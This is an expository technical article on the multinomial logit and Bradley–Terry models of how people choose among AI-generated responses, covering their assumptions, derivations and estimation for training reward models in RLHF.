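# Multinomial logit models of how people choose among AI-generated responses, and what they assume about preference

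## What choices are being modelled, and what does the model say about them?

The multinomial logit model (MNL) gives the probability that a person choosing one option from a finite set will pick a particular one. It is one of a family of statistical models of discrete choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the family's first uses to research on how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose between means of urban transport. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, credit the MNL itself to 1972 work by the economist Daniel McFadden. AI developers now use the model, mostly in its two-option form, to score AI outputs based on which ones people pick, and then train systems to produce outputs with high scores.

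Somebody writes a prompt, such as a question or a description of a picture. One or more generative models produce several responses, each a single text or image, and a person picks one. The responses that the person sees together form a slate. A choice record consists of the prompt, the slate and the chosen response. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) write it as a set of alternatives plus one member of that set, leaving out the prompt to shorten the algebra, and they let the number of alternatives vary between records. The record doesn't show how close the runner-up came or whether the person liked any of the responses.

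### Where the records come from

Most recorded choices are between two responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the simplicity of pairs and their easy fit with probabilistic models of choice. For example, *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses paid annotators recruited through the platform Prolific. Annotators read a scenario in which an AI agent is about to send a message or take some other action for a user, compared two candidate actions and marked the one they preferred. The dataset holds 1,350 such pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people, and two annotators of the same pair agreed on the preference about 78% of the time. The pairs are not a random sample of the agents' outputs, because three language models screened them first. A pair was kept only if all three models found a privacy leak in at least one response and most of the comparative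 verdicts favoured the same response.

Many annotation projects ask for more than a choice between two responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare two responses on a six-step scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", with a separate option if neither was valid. Three to five people judged each of the 40,476 pairs in the final dataset. The team discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and excluded pairs with an average score of zero from reward-model training. A choice model fitted to the remaining pairs is therefore fitted to the clearer cases.

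Volunteers and employees also choose between pairs. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where members of the public type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, continue the conversation if they wish, and then vote. Those who continue compare two whole conversations. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb pilot that built the comparison into live customer support and covered more than 5,000 cases. Forty staff members saw two suggested replies in random order, marked which was better and by how much, and recorded separately whether they adopted a suggestion. The adoption question matters because the better of two replies may still not be good enough to send to a customer.

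Studies that offer people more than two responses usually offer four. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries write a prompt, read one response from each of four anonymous models and pick a favourite. The participants then talked with all four models for at least two minutes and ranked them. In the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators also chose among four responses. In a survey about how its models should behave, OpenAI asked each participant to rank four possible completions of a prompt. Such a ranking can be treated as a series of choices, first from all four, then from the remaining three, then from the last two. The Plackett–Luce model extends the multinomial logit to rankings in this way.

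Image generators produce choice records as a by-product of ordinary use. According to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*, each prompt creates a set of four images. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 331,955 Midjourney images and users' selections from the chat platform Discord. An earlier collection, described in *Human Preference Score* (2023), has sets of varying size because users of that image bot could request different numbers of images. Those users sent the preferred image back to the bot to get refined versions of it, so "preferred" may have meant "most promising to work on". A user who disliked the whole set could write a new prompt instead, which left no pick to record. Some newer products produce no such records because they generate only one image per prompt. Adobe's *Generate images from text descriptions* lists one image per prompt for Firefly Image 5, compared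 with four for Image 3 and Image 4.

An AI judge, meaning a language model that chooses in place of a person, fills in the third part of some choice records, and the resulting file looks the same as an annotator's. To test this substitution, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a profile of each participant and the transcripts of that participant's four conversations, and had it rank the four models. It named the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 68.8%. Across all trials, the simulated rankings gave the four models almost the same relative standing as the human ones, except that the top two changed places. An AI judge of that quality may be good enough for comparing systems yet still predict a given person's choice poorly. Later models may come closer, but results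 from AI judges cannot simply count as results about people.

### The formula

The multinomial logit gives every response a number, its utility. Papers on AI training often use the words "reward" or "score" for the same quantity. Write $u_i$ for the utility of response $i$ and $S$ for the slate. The probability that the person picks $i$ is then

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}$$

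The exponential turns any utility, including a negative one, into a positive weight. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose three responses have utilities 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their weights are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, which total 5.37, so their probabilities of being chosen are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 (which add to 1.01 because of rounding). If the third response is removed, the other two weights stay the same, the total falls to 4.37, and the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. The first response is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the second both before and after the removal.

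That constancy holds for any utilities and any slate. In the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = e^{u_i - u_j}$$

and no other member of the slate appears on the right-hand side. Economists and psychologists call the property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio of two responses' choice probabilities is the same in every slate that contains both. In the example, the 0.19 that belonged to the third response went to the other two in proportion to what they already had, about 0.12 to the first and 0.07 to the second. The formula allows no other division, whatever the three responses contain.

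The probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities. Utilities of 11, 10.5 and 10 produce the same three probabilities as 1.0, 0.5 and 0, because adding 10 to every utility multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels. A higher utility means that people pick a response more often than the ones it is compared with. A record of picks cannot show whether the response is good in any absolute sense.

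In the PRISM-X experiment, people chose among four models: a general-purpose Llama model, a version fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of many people, a version fine-tuned with an additional component for each individual, and a model given a description of the user in its prompt. In the opening round, people picked the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled one in 28.5%, the general-purpose one in 22.0% and the prompted one in 17.7%. Kirk and colleagues analysed these choices with a conditional logit, another name for the multinomial logit, and assigned one utility to each model rather than one to each response. With the general-purpose model fixed at zero, their estimates correspond to utilities of about 0.38 for the individually tuned model, 0.27 for the pooled one and −0.22 for the prompted one. Putting these values into the formula reproduces the four observed shares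 to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

The analyst could have matched the shares whatever people had picked, so the close match is not evidence that the formula is right. The four shares must add to 100%, so only three of them are free to vary, and the analyst has three utilities to set.

With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{u_1}$ gives

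$$P(1 \mid \{1,2\}) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A utility gap of zero gives a probability of one half, a gap of 0.5 gives the 0.62 of the example, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The gap can also be calculated from observed choices. In the Airbnb study, human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's replies in 60.12% of comparisons and the older model's in 33.32%, and expressed no preference in the remaining 6.57%. If the "no preference" answers are excluded, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60.12/33.32, or 0.59. The formula doesn't allow for "no preference", so an analyst has to drop such answers, split them between the two sides or use a different model.

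### What the utilities are for

The utilities of recorded responses are useful to a developer mainly because a neural network can learn to predict utilities for responses that nobody has judged. Developers need these predictions because a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of texts and will hardly ever repeat a recorded response word for word.

Zeng and colleagues describe the standard sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from a vast body of documents, and train it to imitate good example answers. They then collect choice records and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the utility. In practice the reward model is often a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single value at the end of the response. Developers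 adjust the network until the formula gives high probability to the responses people chose, so annotators never have to supply scores.

In the last stage the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the language model near its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual objective, which in one common notation is to maximise

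$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's output for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that change. Without this term, training would push the model towards text that the reward model overrates.

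If training reached its exact optimum, each response's new probability would be its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add to one. Suppose the starting model produced two responses equally often and the reward model scores them 0.5 apart, as in the example above. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model would produce the higher-scoring one 1.65 times as often as the other, the same ratio as in people's picks. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would produce it $e^5$, or about 148, times as often. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the trained system. This is the main reason it matters whether the formula describes people's choices accurately.

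Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choice records, without a separate reward model, and expresses utility in terms of the language model's probabilities.

Neither route is required. Tamber and colleagues got their best results on privacy by showing an AI judge the human annotations for a prompt, including their explanations, and having it compare new responses to that prompt with each other. This keeps information that is lost when each response is reduced to a single number, but it needs human annotations for every training prompt.

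### Why slates of more than two matter

If a dataset contains only one pair of responses, some utility gap will reproduce any split in people's choices exactly, so no result could contradict the formula, even with thousands of choices. A split of 62 to 38 gives a gap of about 0.5, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 2.2. The model can also fit any set of shares from a single slate of four, such as those in PRISM-X. Testing IIA requires comparing the ratio of two responses' shares across different slates, so data from a single slate cannot contradict it.

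Data from several overlapping pairs test the Bradley–Terry model more strictly. If people prefer the first response to the second by 1.65 to 1, and the second to the third by 1.65 to 1, then the model implies that they prefer the first to the third by 2.72 to 1, because the utility gaps add up. Real choices may not fit this prediction. But people still see only two responses at a time, so these comparisons don't directly show how adding another option would affect their choices.

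Testing the formula requires offering the same two responses in slates that differ in their other responses. In the slate with probabilities 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, suppose everyone who picked the third response would switch to the first if the third were removed. The remaining two would then get 0.69 and 0.31, a ratio of about 2.26, but the formula requires the ratio to stay at 1.65. No choice of utilities fits both slates. People could easily behave this way, for instance if the first and third responses were both short and the second was long.

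Larger slates are fairly common in the data described above, but analysts often split them into pairs before fitting a model. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, collected rankings of several responses per prompt and, according to Tang and Feng, converted each ranking into all the pairs it contained. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs. A single pick from four yields three, because the chosen response is paired with each of the others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses this method to expand 3,144 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 comparisons. After the conversion, a response that beat another in a larger slate looks the same as one that beat it head to head. Unless the analyst keeps the original slates, this removes the information that could have exposed a failure of IIA.

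## What must be true of people for the formula to hold?

The multinomial logit implies that the odds between any two responses are the same in every slate that contains both. Conversely, if those odds are constant and no response has a zero chance of being chosen, the formula must hold. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proved this in 1959, before McFadden's work of the early 1970s. His proof doesn't depend on any theory of what goes on in a person's head. Psychologists and economists have since found several such theories that lead to the same formula but differ on where the randomness in people's choices comes from.

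### From constant odds to fixed weights

Luce stated his condition as a Choice Axiom. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) write it as a product in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*. For example, when a person chooses among four images, the probability of picking the first equals the probability of picking either of the first two, times the probability of picking the first when only those two are offered. Luce also assumed positivity, which means that every option in every slate has a probability above zero. With positivity, the axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

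The proof is short. Choose any response as a reference, label it 0 and give it a weight of 1. Give every other response $i$ a weight equal to its odds against the reference in a slate of two:

$$v_i = \frac{P(i \mid \{i,0\})}{P(0 \mid \{i,0\})}$$

Positivity guarantees that the division is possible. Now put $i$, $j$ and the reference in one slate. By IIA the odds of $i$ against the reference are still $v_i$ and those of $j$ are still $v_j$, so the odds of $i$ against $j$ are $v_i/v_j$. By IIA again, the same odds hold in every slate $S$ that contains $i$ and $j$, with or without the reference. Therefore

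$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{v_j}\,P(j \mid S)$$

Add up both sides over all responses $i$ in the slate. The left side is 1, which leaves

$$P(j \mid S) = \frac{v_j}{\sum_{i \in S} v_i}$$

Setting $u_j = \ln v_j$ turns this into the multinomial logit. A different reference would multiply every weight by the same number and leave the probabilities unchanged.

The weights came entirely from slates of two and three responses. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, point out that Luce assumed data on every possible slate, but that slates of these two sizes are enough. This matters for AI responses because nobody could show a person every text a language model might write.

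Positivity is a real restriction because it requires every response to have some chance of being chosen, even a page of gibberish. McFadden defended the condition by arguing that we cannot distinguish a zero probability from a very small one with any dataset. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm drop it because some options are never chosen in real data.

With slates of two only, Luce's axiom has no content at all, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe, because no smaller slate exists to compare with. What the formula then requires is Luce's product rule. Writing $p_{12}$ for the probability that response 1 beats response 2,

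$$p_{12}\,p_{23}\,p_{31} = p_{21}\,p_{32}\,p_{13}$$

Circular preferences can occur by chance, but a circle in one direction must be as likely as a circle in the other. With utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, each circle has a probability of 0.104. Even when pairwise data satisfy this rule for every trio of responses, people's choices from slates of three can violate constant odds.

### Noisy utilities

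Random utility models explain the choices that Luce's weights only describe. They assume that a person attaches to each response a utility plus a random term, $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, and picks the response with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed noise. According to the textbook chapter *Logit* (2009), Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation, A. A. J. Marley then found a noise distribution that yields the formula, and McFadden proved a converse in 1974. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) says that his own approach grew out of Luce's and Marschak's work and was prompted by a problem about the selection of highway routes.

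Marley's distribution is the Gumbel, also known as the double exponential or type I extreme value distribution. In its standard form, the probability that a noise term falls below $x$ is

$$F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$$

The Gumbel distribution is skewed to the right, so large positive deviations are more common than large negative ones. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives its mean as 0.577 and its variance as $\pi^2/6$ when the scale is one, so its standard deviation is about 1.28. Statisticians know it best as a limiting distribution for the largest of many random quantities.

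To derive the formula, suppose that the noise on response $i$ takes the value $x$. Response $i$ beats response $j$ if $\varepsilon_j$ is below $u_i - u_j + x$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-x}e^{u_j-u_i})$. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that $i$ beats all the others is the product of these terms. Averaging over the possible values of $x$, whose density is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, gives

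$$P(i \mid S) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x}) \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\left(-e^{-x}e^{u_j-u_i}\right) dx$$

A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. The factor $\exp(-e^{-x})$ from the density supplies the missing term for $j = i$, so with $A = \sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j-u_i}$ the integral becomes

$$P(i \mid S) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-A e^{-x})\,dx$$

Substitute $t = e^{-x}$:

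$$P(i \mid S) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-At}\,dt = \frac{1}{A} = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}$$

For a slate of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) uses a change of variable in its proof that makes the result easier to picture. Each response has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, with an average rate equal to the response's weight $v_i = e^{u_i}$, and the person takes whichever response rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Picking the response with the highest utility plus Gumbel noise is mathematically the same as picking the one whose clock rings first.

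### When Gumbel noise is the only possibility

Yellott's 1977 theorem gives conditions under which choices that fit the formula imply Gumbel noise. The noise terms must be independent and share one distribution, the difference between two of them must vary continuously over the whole number line, and the model must reproduce Luce's rule for every possible set of utilities. If the slates also include all the pairs and triples that can be formed from at least three options, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, though its location and scale can vary. McFadden's earlier proof needed an extra technical assumption about the noise.

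The theorem fails when every choice is between two options, because Luce's rule then requires only that the difference between two noise terms follow a logistic distribution. Distributions other than the Gumbel also meet this requirement. One is the Gumbel flipped left to right. R. G. Laha constructed another in 1964, with a formula that fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

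The flipped Gumbel model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model for every pair. With utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, for example, the first response beats the second with probability 0.62 under both. In a slate of all three, the flipped Gumbel gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, while the multinomial logit gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Under the flipped Gumbel, the odds of the first response against the second rise from 1.65 in the pair to 1.76 in the slate of three. No number of pairwise choices can distinguish the flipped Gumbel from the multinomial logit, yet they give different probabilities for every slate of three with unequal utilities. Since most recorded choices between AI responses come from pairs, a good Bradley–Terry fit is weak evidence for the multinomial logit in larger slates.

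Thurstone's normal noise is nearly as hard to detect from pairwise choices. Yellott reports that Luce's 1959 book contained a table in which the two models make almost identical pairwise predictions. R. Dawkins published pairwise data in a journal of animal behaviour in 1969, and Luce's rule, Thurstone's model and Dawkins's own threshold model all fitted them very well.

Yellott also gave a reason for using Gumbel noise that does not assume constant odds. Suppose a person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then one from a tray with ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies. The argument depends on multiplying all the drinks equally. If only extra cups of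 coffee are added, the formula shifts probability towards coffee. The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection based on this effect in 1960.

### Choice as a compromise between quality and effort

The formula can also arise without any random term in the utilities. In perturbed utility models, the person in effect chooses the probabilities themselves, trading a high expected utility against the cost of choosing precisely. In the case that leads to the logit, the probabilities $p_i$ maximise

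$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i u_i - \eta \sum_{i \in S} p_i \ln p_i$$

The second sum is negative entropy. It is lowest when all the responses are equally likely and rises to zero when the person picks one with certainty, and $\eta$ sets the price of precision. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the maximum satisfies

$$u_i - \eta(\ln p_i + 1) - \lambda = 0$$

for every $i$, where $\lambda$ is the same for all responses. Solving for $p_i$ shows that it is proportional to $e^{u_i/\eta}$, which with $\eta = 1$ is the multinomial logit.

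Suppose two responses have utilities 0.5 and 0. Always picking the better one yields a total of 0.5, because the entropy term, which rewards imprecision, is zero. Tossing a coin yields an expected utility of 0.25 plus an entropy term of 0.69, or 0.94 in total. Choosing with the logit probabilities, 0.62 and 0.38, yields 0.97, the highest total possible.

Fudenberg and colleagues discuss two ways to interpret the penalty for precision. People may randomise on purpose, as some apparently did in the 2014 and 2015 experiments that the paper cites, neither of which concerned AI responses. Or choosing carefully may take effort, so people tolerate some mistakes. The second interpretation seems more natural for an annotator with two long answers to compare and fifty more tasks to finish.

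Rational inattention theory models that effort explicitly. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), the chooser starts out unsure how good the options are and decides how much to learn by weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting the information. The standard entropy-based measure of that effort leads to a logit. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) interprets one parameter of this logit as the effort required per unit of information, and a second term, specific to each option, as what the person believed about that option beforehand. The second term drops out when the options look interchangeable in advance, and *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) recovers the plain formula in that case. Anonymous responses in random order come close to meeting this condition. But if annotators expect the longer answer to be better before they read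 it, the fitted utility includes that expectation as well as anything they learned by reading.

The noisy-utility and effortful-precision accounts agree partly because of a general result. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that, for a fixed set of options, any sufficiently regular random utility model with additive noise has an equivalent perturbed utility model, as *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) recounts. The two families are not equivalent across slates of different sizes, but Fudenberg and colleagues show that the logit belongs to both. Choice probabilities that fit the formula therefore cannot show which account is right.

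The accounts differ on what would change people's choices. If the randomness comes from people saving effort, shorter responses or higher pay for accuracy should make choices more consistent. If it comes from lasting differences in taste between people, neither would help, since each person would already make the same choice every time.

Zeng and colleagues present a version of perturbed utility in which the chooser has a default policy and incurs a penalty for departing from it. The resulting problem has the same mathematical form as the training objective that balances reward against distance from the starting model. So one expression can describe both an annotator's choices and the language model trained on them, although in training the developer sets the penalty.

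### The assumptions, applied to AI responses

The formula holds whenever the odds are constant and the probabilities are positive, so none of these accounts is necessary. McFadden noted in 1976 that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit as a statistical curve with no theory of choice behind it. A developer who wants only to predict which of two responses people will prefer can use it this way and judge it by its fit. Applying the fitted utilities to other slates and other people requires further assumptions, which the random utility account makes fairly clear.

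Each response must have the same utility whatever appears next to it. For example, an answer that seems thorough beside a one-line reply must not seem padded beside a tighter version of itself. Decoy effects, in which adding an option makes a similar but better one look more attractive, violate this assumption.

The noise must be independent across responses and across people, as Bierlaire states in *Logit with multiple alternatives*. Independence across responses means that if a reader likes one bulleted answer more than its average appeal would suggest, we learn nothing about how the same reader will react to another bulleted answer in the slate. That is hard to believe of responses from one language model, which tend to share a tone and a layout. A random term common to all the options cancels out, as Yellott explains, so a reader's generous mood causes no problem, but tastes that make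 only some of the responses more appealing do. Independence across people also fails when one annotator supplies hundreds of choices, because personal tastes carry over from one record to the next.

Bierlaire's requirement of identical noise means that everyone must be equally erratic. Suppose two responses are 1.0 apart in utility for a careful annotator, who picks the better one with probability 0.73. A hurried annotator with the same opinion of both but twice the noise picks it with probability 0.62. If we pool such people's choices, the odds between two responses no longer stay constant when other responses are added to the slate. Differences in noise between prompts are less harmful, since each prompt has its own responses with their own utilities. If people choose more erratically between poems than between answers to a sum, the estimated utility gaps between poems are smaller, but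 the formula can still hold for each prompt. Comparisons of gaps across prompts become less reliable.

The person must also read and consider every response. If everyone reads the first two of four equally good responses but only half the people read the other two, the first two get 37.5% of the choices each and the last two get 12.5% each. An analyst who applied the formula to these shares would report a utility gap of 1.1 between responses that readers like equally. Random ordering spreads this disadvantage evenly, but the formula still fails. A good response loses more by going unread than a poor one does, so the odds between them would be closer to even in slates of four than in pairs, where people are more likely to read everything. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a model by Manzini and Mariotti (2014) in which people notice only a random subset of the options.

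Finally, the person must pick exactly one response. The formula has no term for having no preference, as some Airbnb staff did, or for writing a new prompt, as some image-bot users did. Leaving such cases out is harmless as long as "none of these" behaves like one more logit option, because IIA then implies that removing it doesn't change the odds between the responses. But if the people who don't pick are mostly those who would otherwise have picked a particular response, the remaining records understate its appeal.

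### What the formula predicts

Constant odds determine what happens when a slate grows. If a new response $k$ joins slate $S$, every response already there keeps the same fraction of its former probability:

$$P(i \mid S \cup \{k\}) = P(i \mid S)\,\big[1 - P(k \mid S \cup \{k\})\big]$$

Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and a third is added, which people choose 30% of the time. Under the formula, each of the first two loses 30% of its probability, leaving 0.43 and 0.27. Economists call this pattern proportional substitution. The percentage lost depends only on how often people choose the new response. If a second long answer is added to a set with one long and one short answer, it must therefore reduce the probability of both by the same percentage.

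The bracketed factor is never above one, so adding a response can never make people more likely to pick another. This property, called regularity, holds in every random utility model, because a response that did not have the highest total before the new one was added cannot have it afterwards. Fudenberg and colleagues note that their additive form of perturbed utility cannot accommodate violations of regularity either. If adding a response raises another's share by more than chance would explain, replacing the Gumbel distribution with a different one will not fix the model.

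Pairwise choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If people pick A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must pick A over C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. For example, if A, B and C have utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, people pick A over B and B over C with probability 0.62 each, and A over C with probability 0.73. The same holds for every model with independent, identically distributed noise, including Thurstone's with normal noise, because the probability of picking one response over another then depends only on the utility gap and rises with it.

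The formula can fail when some responses are much more alike than others. Suppose B is a detailed answer with a spelling mistake, A is the same answer with the mistake corrected, and C is a brief answer in a different style. Perhaps 95% of people would prefer A to B. People divide over detail and brevity, so B might beat C 55% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C at least 95% of the time, and the logit predicts 96%. Yet correcting one word would hardly win over readers who want a short answer, so a result near 57% is more plausible. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) attribute the problem to models that ignore how differentiated the options are. People easily spot a small difference in quality between similar options, but other differences easily outweigh it when the options are dissimilar. He and Natenzon develop a model of pairwise choice that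 takes this into account.

The model also predicts which response people will pick as the *worst*, if they add Gumbel noise to each utility and reject the response with the lowest total. With utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, they reject the last response with probability 0.54, whereas a logit with the signs of the utilities reversed gives 0.51. Yellott attributes to Luce the general result that, unless all the options are equally likely, no noise distribution of this type can make both best and worst picks follow Luce's rule. The conflict arises because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, so reversing it produces a different distribution. It disappears if people looking for the worst option reverse the signs of their utilities and then add fresh Gumbel noise. An annotation scheme that collects both best and worst picks and fits one logit to them therefore assumes a rather specific process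 for rejecting responses.

### What a unit of utility means

Only differences between utilities affect the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. If the noise can have any scale, the formula contains $e^{\mu V_i}$ in place of $e^{u_i}$, where $V_i$ is the utility in some underlying unit and $\mu$ is larger when there is less noise. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that only the product $\mu V_i$ can be inferred from choices. Analysts set $\mu$ to 1 by convention, so utility is measured relative to the noise rather than in a fixed unit of quality. A gap of 1.0 between two responses is about 0.78 standard deviations of the noise on a single response.

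Choices are still noisy when $\mu$ is fixed at 1. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* gives the two limiting cases. As the noise grows without limit, all the responses in a slate approach equal shares, however different they are. As the noise shrinks to zero, people always choose the best response, even if its lead is small.

The gap between two responses' fitted scores can differ between two datasets even when both groups of annotators hold the same opinions, because one group took more care. Halving the noise doubles every gap, so a gap of 0.5, where annotators choose the preferred response 62% of the time, becomes 1.0, where they choose it 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to the more careful choices then gives rewards twice as far apart. If the developer keeps the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, training pushes harder towards the preferred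 response.

The gap in utility between two responses measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much they care about the choice. If 95% of people prefer the politer of two greetings, the gap is 2.9, even if each of them prefers it only slightly. When people split 60 to 40 over two pieces of medical advice, the gap is only 0.4, however strongly they feel.

Reliability has two possible sources. Suppose 88 out of 100 people pick response A over response B, which corresponds to a gap of 2. Perhaps 88 of them would always pick A and the other 12 would always pick B, or perhaps each of the 100 would pick A 88% of the time. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) describes both readings of the logit, with noise that is either fixed for each person or redrawn over time, and favours redrawn noise as more realistic. Xu and colleagues take the other view in their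 example of a language model that recommends recipes, where each recipe has a general appeal and the Gumbel term represents an individual's own taste. A large gap means that people agree with one another if the noise is fixed, but that each person is fairly sure of their choice if it is redrawn each time.

One choice per person cannot separate the two, because both produce the same 88 picks. Asking everyone twice could, since all 100 would repeat their first choice if tastes are fixed, but only about 79% would if each person draws afresh ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$). In the PRISM-X experiment, people's own ratings and rankings often pointed to different favourites. Some of that inconsistency may come from the difference between rating and ranking, but it suggests that people's preferences aren't entirely fixed. How much of the remaining variation lies between people is a separate question, and the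 answer affects whose preferences a fitted utility represents.

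## How are the utilities estimated from recorded choices?

Analysts usually estimate utilities by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The method is older than Luce's axiom. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) cites work of this kind going back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

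### The likelihood and its gradient

Suppose there are $N$ choice records, and in record $n$ a person picked response $c_n$ from slate $S_n$. If the choices are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ u_{c_n} - \ln \sum_{j \in S_n} e^{u_j} \Big]$$

Each recorded choice adds the logarithm of the model's probability for the chosen response to the log-likelihood. In the slate with utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, picking the first response adds ln 0.51, or −0.68. Picking the third adds −1.68, which lowers the total more because that pick was less probable.

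To see how the fit responds to data, differentiate with respect to one utility:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \sum_{n:\, i \in S_n} \big[ \mathbf{1}(c_n = i) - P(i \mid S_n) \big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(c_n = i)$ is 1 if the person picked response $i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore the number of times people chose a response minus the expected number under the model. If someone picks the third response in the slate above, the gradient is +0.81 for that response, −0.51 for the first and −0.31 for the second. A small step in this direction raises the utility of the chosen response and lowers the others, with larger decreases for responses that had higher predicted probabilities.

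The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero at its maximum, so the expected number of picks for each response equals the observed number. This is why the utilities fitted to the single slate in PRISM-X reproduced the observed shares.

Analysts often write utility as a weighted sum of known features, $u_i = \theta \cdot \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ lists the features of response $i$ and $\theta$ holds the weights to be estimated. The gradient becomes

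$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \phi_{c_n} - \sum_{j \in S_n} P(j \mid S_n)\, \phi_j \Big]$$

which is the features of the chosen response minus the features the model expected. If the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and a person picks a 300-word answer when the model expected 220 words on average, that record contributes +0.8 and pushes the weight on length upwards.

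In this example, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the sum over records of the variance of length within each slate, calculated with the model's probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave. With several features, the covariance matrix replaces the variance, and the log-likelihood is still concave. Any point with a zero gradient is therefore a global maximum, so an optimization routine will not get stuck at a lower local maximum.

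When a neural network computes the utilities, the log-likelihood is still concave in the utilities but generally not in the network's parameters, because the utilities are no longer linear in those parameters. The second derivative gains a term that multiplies each response's chosen-minus-expected difference by the curvature of the network's output, and this term can have either sign. The log-likelihood may therefore have many local maxima, and the starting parameters and the order of the data can affect which one training approaches. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat everything except the network's last layer as a fixed list of features to keep the mathematics tractable. They acknowledge that InstructGPT's developers could train the earlier layers too.

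### What the choices leave undetermined

Only differences between utilities affect choices, so the reward function that maximises the likelihood is generally not unique. Zeng and colleagues point out that it becomes unique if the analyst fixes the reward of a reference response. Zhu and colleagues instead require the parameters to sum to zero.

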